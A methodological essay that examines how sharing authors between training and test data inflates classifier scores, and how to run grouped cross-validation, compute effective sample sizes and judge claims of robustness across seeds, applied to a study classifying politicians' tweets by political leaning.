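The clearest controlled comparison comes from medicine, where a data set often contains many records per patient. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, illustrate the problem with four people who each walk at a constant speed. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two with Parkinson's disease at 0.6 and 0.2. If the researcher splits the records at random, the program is trained on other measurements of the same people it is tested on, and it is always right. If it is tested on people who are not in the training data, its accuracy is about 50 per cent.

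Saeb and colleagues then used real recordings from 30 people who carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, lying down, walking and climbing or descending stairs. They trained the same type of classifier on the same data and changed only the split. When they split by record, the error was misleadingly low and stayed at about 2 per cent, however many people or folds they used. When they split by person, it was 27 per cent with two people, 9 per cent with all 30 people and two folds, and about 7 per cent with 30 folds.

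They checked both estimates against the true error in a simulation. Each simulated person had a disease effect, a fixed personal offset and noise that changed from record to record, and the trained classifiers were tested on ten new people. Splitting by person gave an error close to that on the new people, while splitting by record gave one that was far too low. The gap narrowed as the number of people grew from 4 to 32, because individuals became harder to identify. The political-polarity study has many more people, but a tweet also contains many more clues to who wrote it than the ten measurements per record in the simulation gave about each person.

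In a review of 62 papers on health predictions from phones and wearable sensors, Saeb and colleagues found 28 that split their data by record. Among papers with usable figures, the median error was 5.6 per cent for those that split by record and 13.0 per cent for those that split by person. The papers studied different problems, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the smartphone experiment.

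Max Little, who reviewed the paper before publication, disagreed with its remedy. In Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, he argues that records can cluster by person and still be independent draws from one overall mixture, in which case a random split satisfies the usual assumptions of cross-validation. Holding out a whole person breaks those assumptions because the training and test data no longer have the same distribution. The model may then do badly because its training data lack part of the pattern. He adds that splitting by person doesn't remove other shortcuts. If all the healthy participants are younger, a model can still use signs of age to identify them. He advises trying both splits and looking for a shortcut if the results differ.

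Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, answers that the intended use should determine how the data are split. A program for new patients needs to be tested on new patients, while a program that follows one patient over time should be trained on that patient's past data and tested on later data. Saeb and colleagues reply that with a random split and few patients, one could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses.

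Little's assumption fits a tool that will be used on the same people it was trained on. A classifier for senators' future tweets could reasonably train on their old tweets and test on later ones. But Xiao and colleagues also use their model to estimate the leanings of about 51,000 accounts across the United States, nearly all of them absent from the training data. For that use, only a test on unseen accounts gives a relevant score. Little's point about lost patterns also matters less with hundreds of accounts than with a handful.

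### Evidence from Twitter

*LOBO* (Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2018) tested programs that detect automated accounts, or bots. The name stands for "leave one botnet out", because the researchers removed one family of bots from the training data and tested the program on that family. They used 500 accounts from each of 14 families, with an equal number of ordinary users, and repeated each test 100 times with new samples.

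Over the 13 families with published results, accuracy averaged 94.3 per cent when the program was trained on all families, and 57.5 per cent on the family left out of training. These figures are not quite comparable. The first is almost identical for every family, so it probably covers the whole test set, including ordinary users, while the second covers only bots from the omitted family. But the drop is large enough to leave little doubt that the program relied on training examples from each family.

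For most families, the standard deviation over the repetitions was below 4 percentage points. The exceptions were 24 points for a family that tweets quotations from *Star Wars* novels and 13 points for one that advertises mobile apps. A low standard deviation did not mean that the program performed well. It recognised only 0.7 per cent of a family that retweeted an Italian politician, and the results were almost equally poor in every repetition.

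In a further experiment, Echeverría and colleagues added a few accounts from the missing family to the training data. The table shows the percentage of the family's remaining accounts that the program then recognised.

| Bot family | None added | 2 added | 16 added | 256 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Star Wars* quotations | 59.4 | 71.7 | 98.8 | 100 |
| Retweeters of an Italian politician | 0.8 | 1.7 | 86.8 | 98.3 |
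| Job advertisements | 4.0 | 17.8 | 95.2 | 99.5 |
| Bots caught by decoy accounts | 80.0 | 79.7 | 80.0 | 84.3 |

For three of these families, 16 accounts were enough to produce most of the gain, so even a small overlap can matter. But leaving out a botnet is a bigger change than leaving out an account, because it removes a whole type of behaviour. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how much BERT gains from recognising individual politicians.

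A hate speech classifier can score well by learning how two or three people write if they wrote much of the data and their tweets appear in both the training and the test set. *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018) reports that in a widely used collection of tweets, one user wrote 1,927 of those labelled racist, and two others wrote 1,320 and 964 of those labelled sexist. The review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) reports that two users produced 65 per cent of the hate speech and that their tweets appear in both sets.

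Arango, Pérez and Poblete, in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, examined how earlier studies had validated their models on this collection. According to *You Are What You Tweet* (2020), their remedy was to allow at most 250 tweets per user and category, add hateful tweets from another collection, and split by user. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Hate Speech Detection Using a Data Augmentation Approach* (2021) reports that these changes improved performance on other data sets. The added tweets may explain part of that improvement. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, also found much lower scores under realistic conditions with less bias in the data, but that bias involved topics as well as authors.

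A split by user doesn't always produce a low score. In *On-the-fly Detection of Autogenerated Tweets*, Lundberg, Nordqvist and Matosevic (2018) divided about 1,750 users into ten folds and put each user's tweets, 5,000 in total, in that user's fold. Their best program found 98 per cent of the automatically generated tweets. They did not report results for a random split, so we cannot tell how much the score would have risen if training and test data had shared accounts. Many weather bots also use the same vocabulary, so a test account's wording could have appeared in the training data through another account.

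*Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) warns about the same overlap in mental health research, citing earlier work that found results inflated by 5 to 10 percentage points when the same users appear in training and test data. That figure comes from authorship tasks, where the aim is to recognise the writer, so it is a poor guide to political classification.

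### How to run grouped cross-validation

A grouped split puts all tweets from an account in the same set, either training or test. In grouped cross-validation, the developer assigns each account, with all its tweets, to one fold.

1. **Choose the group.** The account is the obvious unit, but a politician may have an official and a campaign account, which belong together. *CHiPS* (2026), a study of Romanian authors, puts all parts of a work in one group and cuts texts into smaller pieces only after the split.

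2. **Look for copies.** Grouping by account does not separate identical texts from different accounts, such as retweets or party slogans. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) found that about 61 per cent of test texts in two sets of purchase records also appeared in training under a random split. Grouping by text reduced this to zero. Artificial variants cause similar trouble. In *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026), 50.2 per cent of randomly chosen test records were linked to training records through such variants. The remedy was to split the original posts first and keep each variant with its original. These two counts measure how common copies are, not how much they raise accuracy.

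3. **Assign accounts to folds.** Equal numbers of accounts can give very unequal numbers of tweets. A simple method sorts the accounts from largest to smallest and puts each into the fold that has the fewest tweets so far.

4. **Balance the categories.** The developer can apply this method to Democrats and Republicans separately, so that each fold gets a similar share of both. Balancing many traits at once may be impossible. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) balances its main label in a split by user but leaves countries unbalanced, because balancing them would have discarded most of the examples.

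5. **Keep validation accounts separate too.** Xiao and colleagues stop each training phase when the F1 score on validation tweets first drops. Their validation tweets come from the same accounts as the training tweets, so learning authors' habits can keep raising that score. With unfamiliar validation accounts, training might stop earlier.

6. **Train, test and check.** Each fold serves as the test part once. Before training, the developer counts the accounts that appear on both sides, which should be none, and afterwards reports the number of accounts as well as tweets in each fold.

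For example, if eight accounts have 900, 500, 400, 300, 300, 200, 200 and 200 tweets, the third step produces three folds of 1,100, 1,000 and 900 tweets. The largest fold has two accounts and the others have three, so balancing tweets doesn't balance accounts. If one account wrote more than a third of all tweets, no assignment could make the folds equal. The developer would have to accept the imbalance or limit the number of tweets per account, as Arango and colleagues did.

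A data set that keeps growing needs a fixed rule for splitting, because a new random shuffle could move old accounts from training to test without anyone noticing. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends assigning groups with a hash, a function that always turns the same name into the same number. But a hash ignores size and party, so small data sets may end up with uneven folds.

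### How many tweets the test set is really worth

Grouping by account also changes how to calculate uncertainty. The usual standard error assumes that the 127,000 test tweets are independent, but a model that misreads a senator's sarcasm will probably misclassify many of that senator's tweets.

Suppose a test set has N accounts with m tweets each, and the model is right on a tweet with probability p. Let ρ be the correlation between the results, right or wrong, on two tweets from the same account, and let different accounts be independent. Each result has variance p(1 − p). The number of correct answers is a sum of Nm results. Its variance contains Nm variances and, counting each pair in both orders, Nm(m − 1) covariances within accounts:

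Var(number correct) = Nm × p(1 − p) + Nm(m − 1) × ρ × p(1 − p)

Dividing by (Nm)² gives the variance of accuracy:

Var(accuracy) = [p(1 − p)/(Nm)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the usual variance for independent tweets. The second, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, multiplies that variance to account for the correlation. Dividing the number of tweets by this second factor gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent tweets that would give the same precision.

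Xiao and colleagues do not report ρ, so the table tries several values, with m = 220 and BERT's tweet-level accuracy of 0.8586.

| Assumed ρ | 1 + (m − 1)ρ | Effective number of tweets | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 127,000 | 0.0010 |
| 0.01 | 3.2 | 40,000 | 0.0017 |
| 0.05 | 12.0 | 10,600 | 0.0034 |
| 0.10 | 22.9 | 5,500 | 0.0047 |
| 0.20 | 44.8 | 2,800 | 0.0065 |

Even a correlation of 0.05 more than triples the standard error. It means that true accuracy varies between accounts with a standard deviation of √[0.05 × p(1 − p)], or about 8 percentage points. BERT could plausibly vary that much, for example by getting 95 per cent of one politician's tweets right and 75 per cent of another's.

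Collecting more tweets from the same accounts would hardly help. With ρ = 0.05, ten times as many tweets per account would raise the effective number of tweets only from 10,600 to 11,400, while twice as many accounts would double it.

The standard error is larger when accounts differ in size. The formula still works if we replace m with Σmᵢ²/Σmᵢ, where mᵢ is the number of tweets from account i. If the standard deviation of the account sizes equals their mean, this doubles m to 440. With ρ = 0.05, the effective number falls to about 5,500 and the standard error rises to 0.0047.

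The study's own folds cannot show this uncertainty because they all draw their tweets at random from the same politicians, which keeps sampling noise between folds near 0.001 whatever ρ is. In grouped folds, each test part would contain a different set of about 115 politicians. With ρ = 0.05, sampling noise alone would give the tweet-level scores a spread of about 0.007. The spread would be larger because the folds now included differences between people, not because the model had become less reliable.

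### Resampling whole accounts

The bootstrap, used earlier to compare two models, can account for this without an estimate of ρ if it draws whole accounts instead of single tweets. The developer saves the account, true label and model's prediction for every test tweet. Each bootstrap sample contains as many accounts as the test set, and an account drawn twice contributes all its tweets twice. The interval is calculated from the accuracy or F1 scores of these samples.

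If all accounts have the same number of tweets, the standard error of accuracy can be computed more simply, as the standard deviation of the accounts' accuracies divided by the square root of the number of accounts. With 577 accounts and ρ = 0.05, the measured accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 0.081, and 0.081/√577 is again 0.0034.

The bootstrap leaves out training variance because it keeps the trained model fixed. With only ten or twenty accounts, the interval is usually too narrow, and one very active account can dominate it.

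Resampling by account corrects the width of a confidence interval but not its centre. With ρ = 0.05, the 95 per cent interval for BERT's accuracy on politicians' tweets grows from 0.857–0.861 to 0.852–0.865. If BERT scores higher because it was trained on other tweets by the same politicians, the wider interval is still centred on the inflated score. Only a test on politicians who are absent from the training data can remove that inflation.

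## How to judge a claim that results are robust

A small standard deviation can surround an inflated score, so it does not by itself make a result robust. A result is robust if it changes little when something else changes. Four questions help to check such a claim:

1. What varied, and what stayed fixed?
2. How large a change would matter?
3. Do the runs rule out a change that large?
4. Does the conclusion, such as the ranking of the models, hold in each run?

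### What varied, and what stayed fixed

Stable results across random seeds may be weak evidence of robustness if the seed controls only a small part of the experiment. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (Kumar, 2026) classifies texts with a language model that fills in masked words. For each text and label, Kumar asked the model a yes-or-no question, such as whether a comment expresses gratitude, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The model always returns the same probabilities for the same question. The seed only determines which 200 labelled examples Kumar used to set the threshold for a "yes".

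Across three seeds, the F1 score pooled over all labels was 26.61 ± 0.00 on emotional comments and 48.77 ± 0.00 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Kumar calls these results "perfectly seed-stable". The candidate thresholds ran from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, so different samples could easily lead to the same one. The model, the test texts and the question wording also stayed the same.

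The wording affected F1 far more than the seed did. On the court cases, asking about a "violation" lowered F1 from 48.8 to 40.6. On Reuters news articles, asking for the main topic raised F1 from 60.6 to 80.5. Kumar reports these results and states what the seed controls, so a careful reader can see that the ± 0.00 covers little of the variation.

Intervals from resampling the test set leave out variation across seeds. Yuan and Zobel varied the seed for transformer models, the family that includes BERT, and measured a standard deviation in F1 above 0.075 in 9 of 11 cases.

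"Robust" can also mean resistant to changes in the input. A model has certified local robustness on an input if software can prove that no small change to that input alters the model's answer. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that this property had a standard deviation of 28.8 per cent over ten seeds, with a gap of 83 per cent between the best and worst models. An earlier study of image classifiers, which the paper cites for comparison, found a standard deviation of only 0.1 per cent in accuracy over 50 seeds. The models and tasks differed, but a model's accuracy can clearly be stable across seeds while its resistance to altered inputs varies.

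### How large a change would matter

Whether a spread is small or large depends on the decision at hand. If a company would replace its classifier for a gain of one point, a change of one point matters. When comparing methods, it is natural to judge the spread against the claimed gain. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports that its best and worst seeds differed by 7.7 points, more than the largest effect of any change to the data or training recipe (6.3 points).

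A limit on the change between two runs can be turned into a limit on the standard deviation. If scores are independent and normally distributed with a true spread of σ, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. It exceeds

1.96 × √2 × σ = 2.77σ

in only 5 per cent of cases. A developer who wants retraining to change accuracy by less than one point 95 per cent of the time therefore needs a σ of at most 0.36 points.

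### Do the runs rule out a change that large?

A non-significant difference does not establish that two models are equally good. Equivalence testing can support that conclusion. Before seeing any scores, the researcher chooses a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter, and then runs two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level. One tests whether the true difference is above −δ, and the other whether it is below +δ. Both succeed exactly when

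d − t × SE > −δ and d + t × SE < δ

Here d is the observed difference, SE is its standard error, and t cuts off the top 5 per cent of the t distribution. The whole 90 per cent confidence interval must lie between the margins −δ and +δ. A 90 per cent interval is enough because the true difference can't be beyond both margins at once, so the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence stays at 5 per cent.

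Suppose two models have mean accuracies of 0.840 and 0.838 over five independent runs each, and differences smaller than 0.010 are considered negligible. If both have a standard deviation of 0.004, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.003 to 0.007. The whole interval is within the margin of ±0.010, so the models can be treated as equivalent. If the standard deviation is 0.016, the interval runs from −0.017 to 0.021, which is too wide to show whether they are equivalent. A t-test finds no significant difference in either case.

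With a margin of 0.005, even the more precise example would fail the equivalence test. Showing equivalence also takes more runs than many studies have. If two models are truly equal and their spread is as large as the margin, a study needs about 22 runs per model for a 90 per cent chance of showing equivalence, or about seven if the spread is half the margin.

If we correct for the training data that the folds share and again assume uncorrelated scores, the 90 per cent interval for BERT's lead over Complete PEM on politicians' accounts runs from −0.0004 to 0.0100. The upper end just reaches a margin of one point (0.01), so the five folds do not show that the two models are equivalent within that margin.

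A claim that a single method is stable needs an upper limit on the method's spread. That limit is 2.9 times the observed spread for five runs and 6.3 times for three. In *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on synthetic inputs that people cannot read. Under the heading "Robustness across random seeds", they report three runs per setting. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, one model scored 78.09 ± 0.16 with their method and 77.41 ± 0.15 with a rival method. With three runs, the true spread behind the 0.16 could be as large as 1.0 point, which is more than the lead of 0.68.

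Zhang and colleagues state that three runs are too few to establish statistical significance. Taken alone, this lead would be significant under Welch's t-test (t = 5.4, p = 0.006), but the test assumes normally distributed scores, and three scores are too few to check that.

### Does the conclusion hold in each run?

A conclusion can hold across seeds even when the score varies. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes an experiment with five fine-tuned models for each combination of base model and data set. In the most variable case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. But fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful than their base models in every case. The direction of the effect is well supported, although a single run would give only a rough idea of its size.

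*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) reports the result of every run. The researchers fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 under four conditions, using five seeds for each, and measured how its preference for certain sentence patterns changed.

| Condition | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified | +0.76 | +0.68 | +0.84 | +0.71 | +0.66 |
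| Attenuated | −0.47 | −0.39 | −0.49 | −0.42 | −0.38 |
| Reverse | −0.32 | −0.24 | −0.35 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Control | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.06 | −0.02 | +0.04 |

In the first three conditions, all five runs change in the same direction. If a condition had no effect and each run were equally likely to go up or down, all five would still agree 1 time in 16, so the size of the changes also matters. The weakest effect outside the control condition is 0.24, four times the largest change in the control.

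*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports that, with the original seed, the error score of a fine-tuned model entered in the competition fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew from 2,000 to 2,600 examples, a difference of 14 test items out of 1,000. The part of this improvement between 2,000 and 2,348 examples was statistically significant, with a 95 per cent interval that excluded zero.

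The developers then repeated the training with three new seeds. When the training set grew from 2,000 to 2,600 examples, the error changed by −0.001, +0.005 and −0.001. The average error across the four training sizes ranged from 0.0397 to 0.0407, a difference of one test item. The interval had accounted for sampling noise but not training variance.

Rankings can change in the same way. Zhang and colleagues ran each setting in their main experiment once and later repeated six of them. In at least three of those six, the winner between their method and ordinary training text changed when they averaged three runs. On mathematical word problems, for example, their method led 94.16 to 93.93 in the main table but trailed 93.78 to 93.93 on average. For ordinary text, all six averages match the single-run scores to the last printed digit. Independent runs would almost never produce that, so at least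 one of the two tables is probably described incorrectly.

Requiring every run to agree becomes a stricter test as the number of runs grows. A model with a true win rate of 90 per cent has a 59 per cent chance of winning five out of five runs, but only a 12 per cent chance of winning 20 out of 20. With many runs, the share of wins is more useful than whether the model won every run.

### How to compare two spreads

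Some claims concern the spreads themselves, for instance that one method is more stable than another. For independent runs with normally distributed scores, the standard method is the F test, which divides one variance by the other:

F = s₁² / s₂²

With five runs each, F must exceed 9.6 for the difference in spread to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the larger standard deviation must be about 3.1 times the smaller. The table gives the required ratio for other numbers of runs, and the chance of detecting a difference if one true spread is twice the other.

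| Runs per model | Required ratio of standard deviations | Chance of detecting a true ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.2 | 10% |
| 5 | 3.1 | 21% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 20 | 1.6 | 83% |

The F test is fragile because extreme scores affect a variance much more than a mean. For independent runs, the variance of s² is

Var(s²) = σ⁴ × [2/(n − 1) + κ/n]

The excess kurtosis κ is zero for a normal distribution and positive if extreme scores are more common. The F test assumes that κ is zero. If it isn't, more runs do not make the test accurate, because the sampling variance of a variance estimate has one term that depends on κ and one that does not, and both shrink at about the same rate as runs are added.

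Occasional failed runs can raise the F test's false-positive rate from 5 per cent to at least 44 per cent. Suppose two identical methods fail like the classifier described earlier, which usually scored 0.80 ± 0.01 but dropped to 0.50 in one run out of five. Each method has a 33 per cent chance of completing five runs without a failure, so the chance that only one of the two has failures is 2 × 0.33 × 0.67, or 44 per cent. The F test will then give a significant result, because one standard deviation is at least 0.13 and the other is about 0.01.

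Levene's test is less sensitive to this problem. Its usual modern form compares how far each group's runs are, on average, from the group's median. With five runs it rarely detects a difference, so printing the individual scores is more helpful.

The F test also assumes that the two sets of runs are independent. If both scores come from the same runs, such as a tweet-level and an account-level score for each trained model, the Pitman-Morgan test is appropriate. It adds and subtracts the two scores, X and Y, in each run and relies on the identity

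Cov(X + Y, X − Y) = Var(X) − Var(Y)

The spreads are equal only if the sums and differences are uncorrelated. The test therefore calculates their correlation r over the n runs and compares

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

with a t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. It needs the score of every run, and it also assumes normality.

### Stable on one test set, unstable on another

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They changed only the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. On the usual test set, MNLI, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the examples.

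The researchers then tested the same models on HANS, the set of sentence pairs built to test grammar. In some pairs, the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. If a doctor visited a lawyer, it does not follow that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, while guessing would have given 50 per cent. Accuracy varied mainly in one of six categories, where the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. Scores on the other five were fairly consistent.

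A model can do well on MNLI either by learning some grammar or by assuming that the second sentence follows from the first when they share words. MNLI has too few examples that separate these strategies, so the seed can determine which one a model learns. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues on the same 100 models. They found that the models that handle grammar and those that rely on shared words occupy separate low-error regions in the space of possible weights.

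More recent models show similar contrasts. Cho and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal activity of language models and found a standard deviation below 0.01 when they tested within the same domain. For two of the language models, it rose to about 0.20 when they tested the classifier on another data set. They used only three seeds, so 0.20 is a rough estimate, but it is too large to ignore.

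Models can also get similar results on one measure and very different results on another, even on the same test. The three models in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* differed widely in accuracy, but they all wrote their reasoning entirely in Greek, as intended, and its length stayed between 132 and 152 words.

A seed that does well on one set of examples may not do well on the next. Jordan fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times and took the 15 per cent of models that did best on validation data. On the test data, they were only 0.09 points better than average. Certified robustness carried over better in one data set, with a correlation of 0.96 between two test sets, but in another the correlation was only 0.46.

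### The political-polarity study's two claims

Xiao and colleagues retrained every model, published the spreads and tested on people outside the training data, which is more than many researchers do. Their results are detailed enough to check their claims that performance is robust and that it is more robust for tweets than for accounts.

The seed and the random division of the tweets varied, while the politicians, the period, the party labels, the model settings and the set of unobserved accounts stayed fixed. The spreads therefore measure how much the results vary when someone retrains the same models on another random part of the same collection.

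Xiao and colleagues did not set a margin, so the table uses three examples. For each margin, it gives the number of accuracies for which two runs would differ by more than the margin at most 5 per cent of the time, even if the true spread were at the upper end of its 95 per cent interval. With five runs, the observed standard deviation must be below the margin divided by (2.77 × 2.87). The calculation assumes normal, independent scores, and the margins were chosen after the results were known, so they only illustrate the method.

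| Largest acceptable change between two runs | Observed spread must be below | Tweet-level accuracies that pass | Account-level accuracies that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.0013 | 11 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| 3 points | 0.0038 | 15 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| 10 points | 0.0126 | 16 of 16 | 10 of 16 |

The claim of robust performance is reasonable for most tweet-level scores. For account-level scores, whether it holds depends heavily on the margin and the model. Six account-level accuracies fail even with a ten-point margin, and five of these belong to BERTweet or the two variants of PEM without attention.

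The study's most important comparison is reliable. On the unobserved accounts, Complete PEM scores 8.0 points higher than BERTweet, the better of the two BERT models. That gap is about four times the expected standard deviation of a difference between single runs, so Complete PEM almost certainly scored higher in every fold. On the politicians' tweets, BERT's 2.5-point lead over the next model is equally reliable.

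Other rankings are less certain. Polarized PEM, BERTweet and Complete PEM score within 0.0006 of each other on the politicians' tweets, so their order is uncertain even if the spreads are very small. On the unobserved accounts, if scores are normally distributed and uncorrelated, a single run of Complete PEM would score below Polarized PEM about 19 per cent of the time and below its variant without attention about 33 per cent of the time. The best model on these accounts probably differed in at least one fold.

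The results do not support a broader claim that the models would perform as well on other politicians, in other years or with other settings. BERT's large drop on the unobserved accounts gives reason to doubt it, and overlap between authors may have raised all the scores on politicians. A more precise claim would be that, over five random splits of the same politicians' tweets, with new seeds and unchanged settings, tweet-level accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.39 points.

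The claim that tweet-level performance is more robust has strong support if "robust" means a smaller standard deviation. The account-level standard deviation is 2.5 to 29 times the tweet-level one. Both scores come from the same runs, so the right test is Pitman-Morgan, which depends on the correlation between them. Xiao and colleagues do not publish the individual scores needed to calculate that correlation, but the least favourable case is zero correlation. In that case, with five runs, the ratio must exceed 3.9 for the difference to be significant, and any correlation, positive or negative, would lower that threshold. The ratio exceeds 3.9 in 14 of the 16 pairs, so those differences are significant whatever the correlation, provided the scores are normally distributed.

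The exceptions are Polarized and Complete PEM on the unobserved accounts, with ratios of 2.7 and 2.5. Those differences would be significant only if the correlation between the tweet-level and account-level scores were above about 0.76 for Polarized and 0.82 for Complete PEM.

Account-level accuracy is higher than tweet-level accuracy for every model, and its larger spread does not make it less trustworthy for someone who wants to classify accounts. The data support this wording: "Account-level accuracy varied more between runs than tweet-level accuracy, with standard deviations of 0.26 to 2.44 points, partly because the test sets contained far fewer accounts than tweets."
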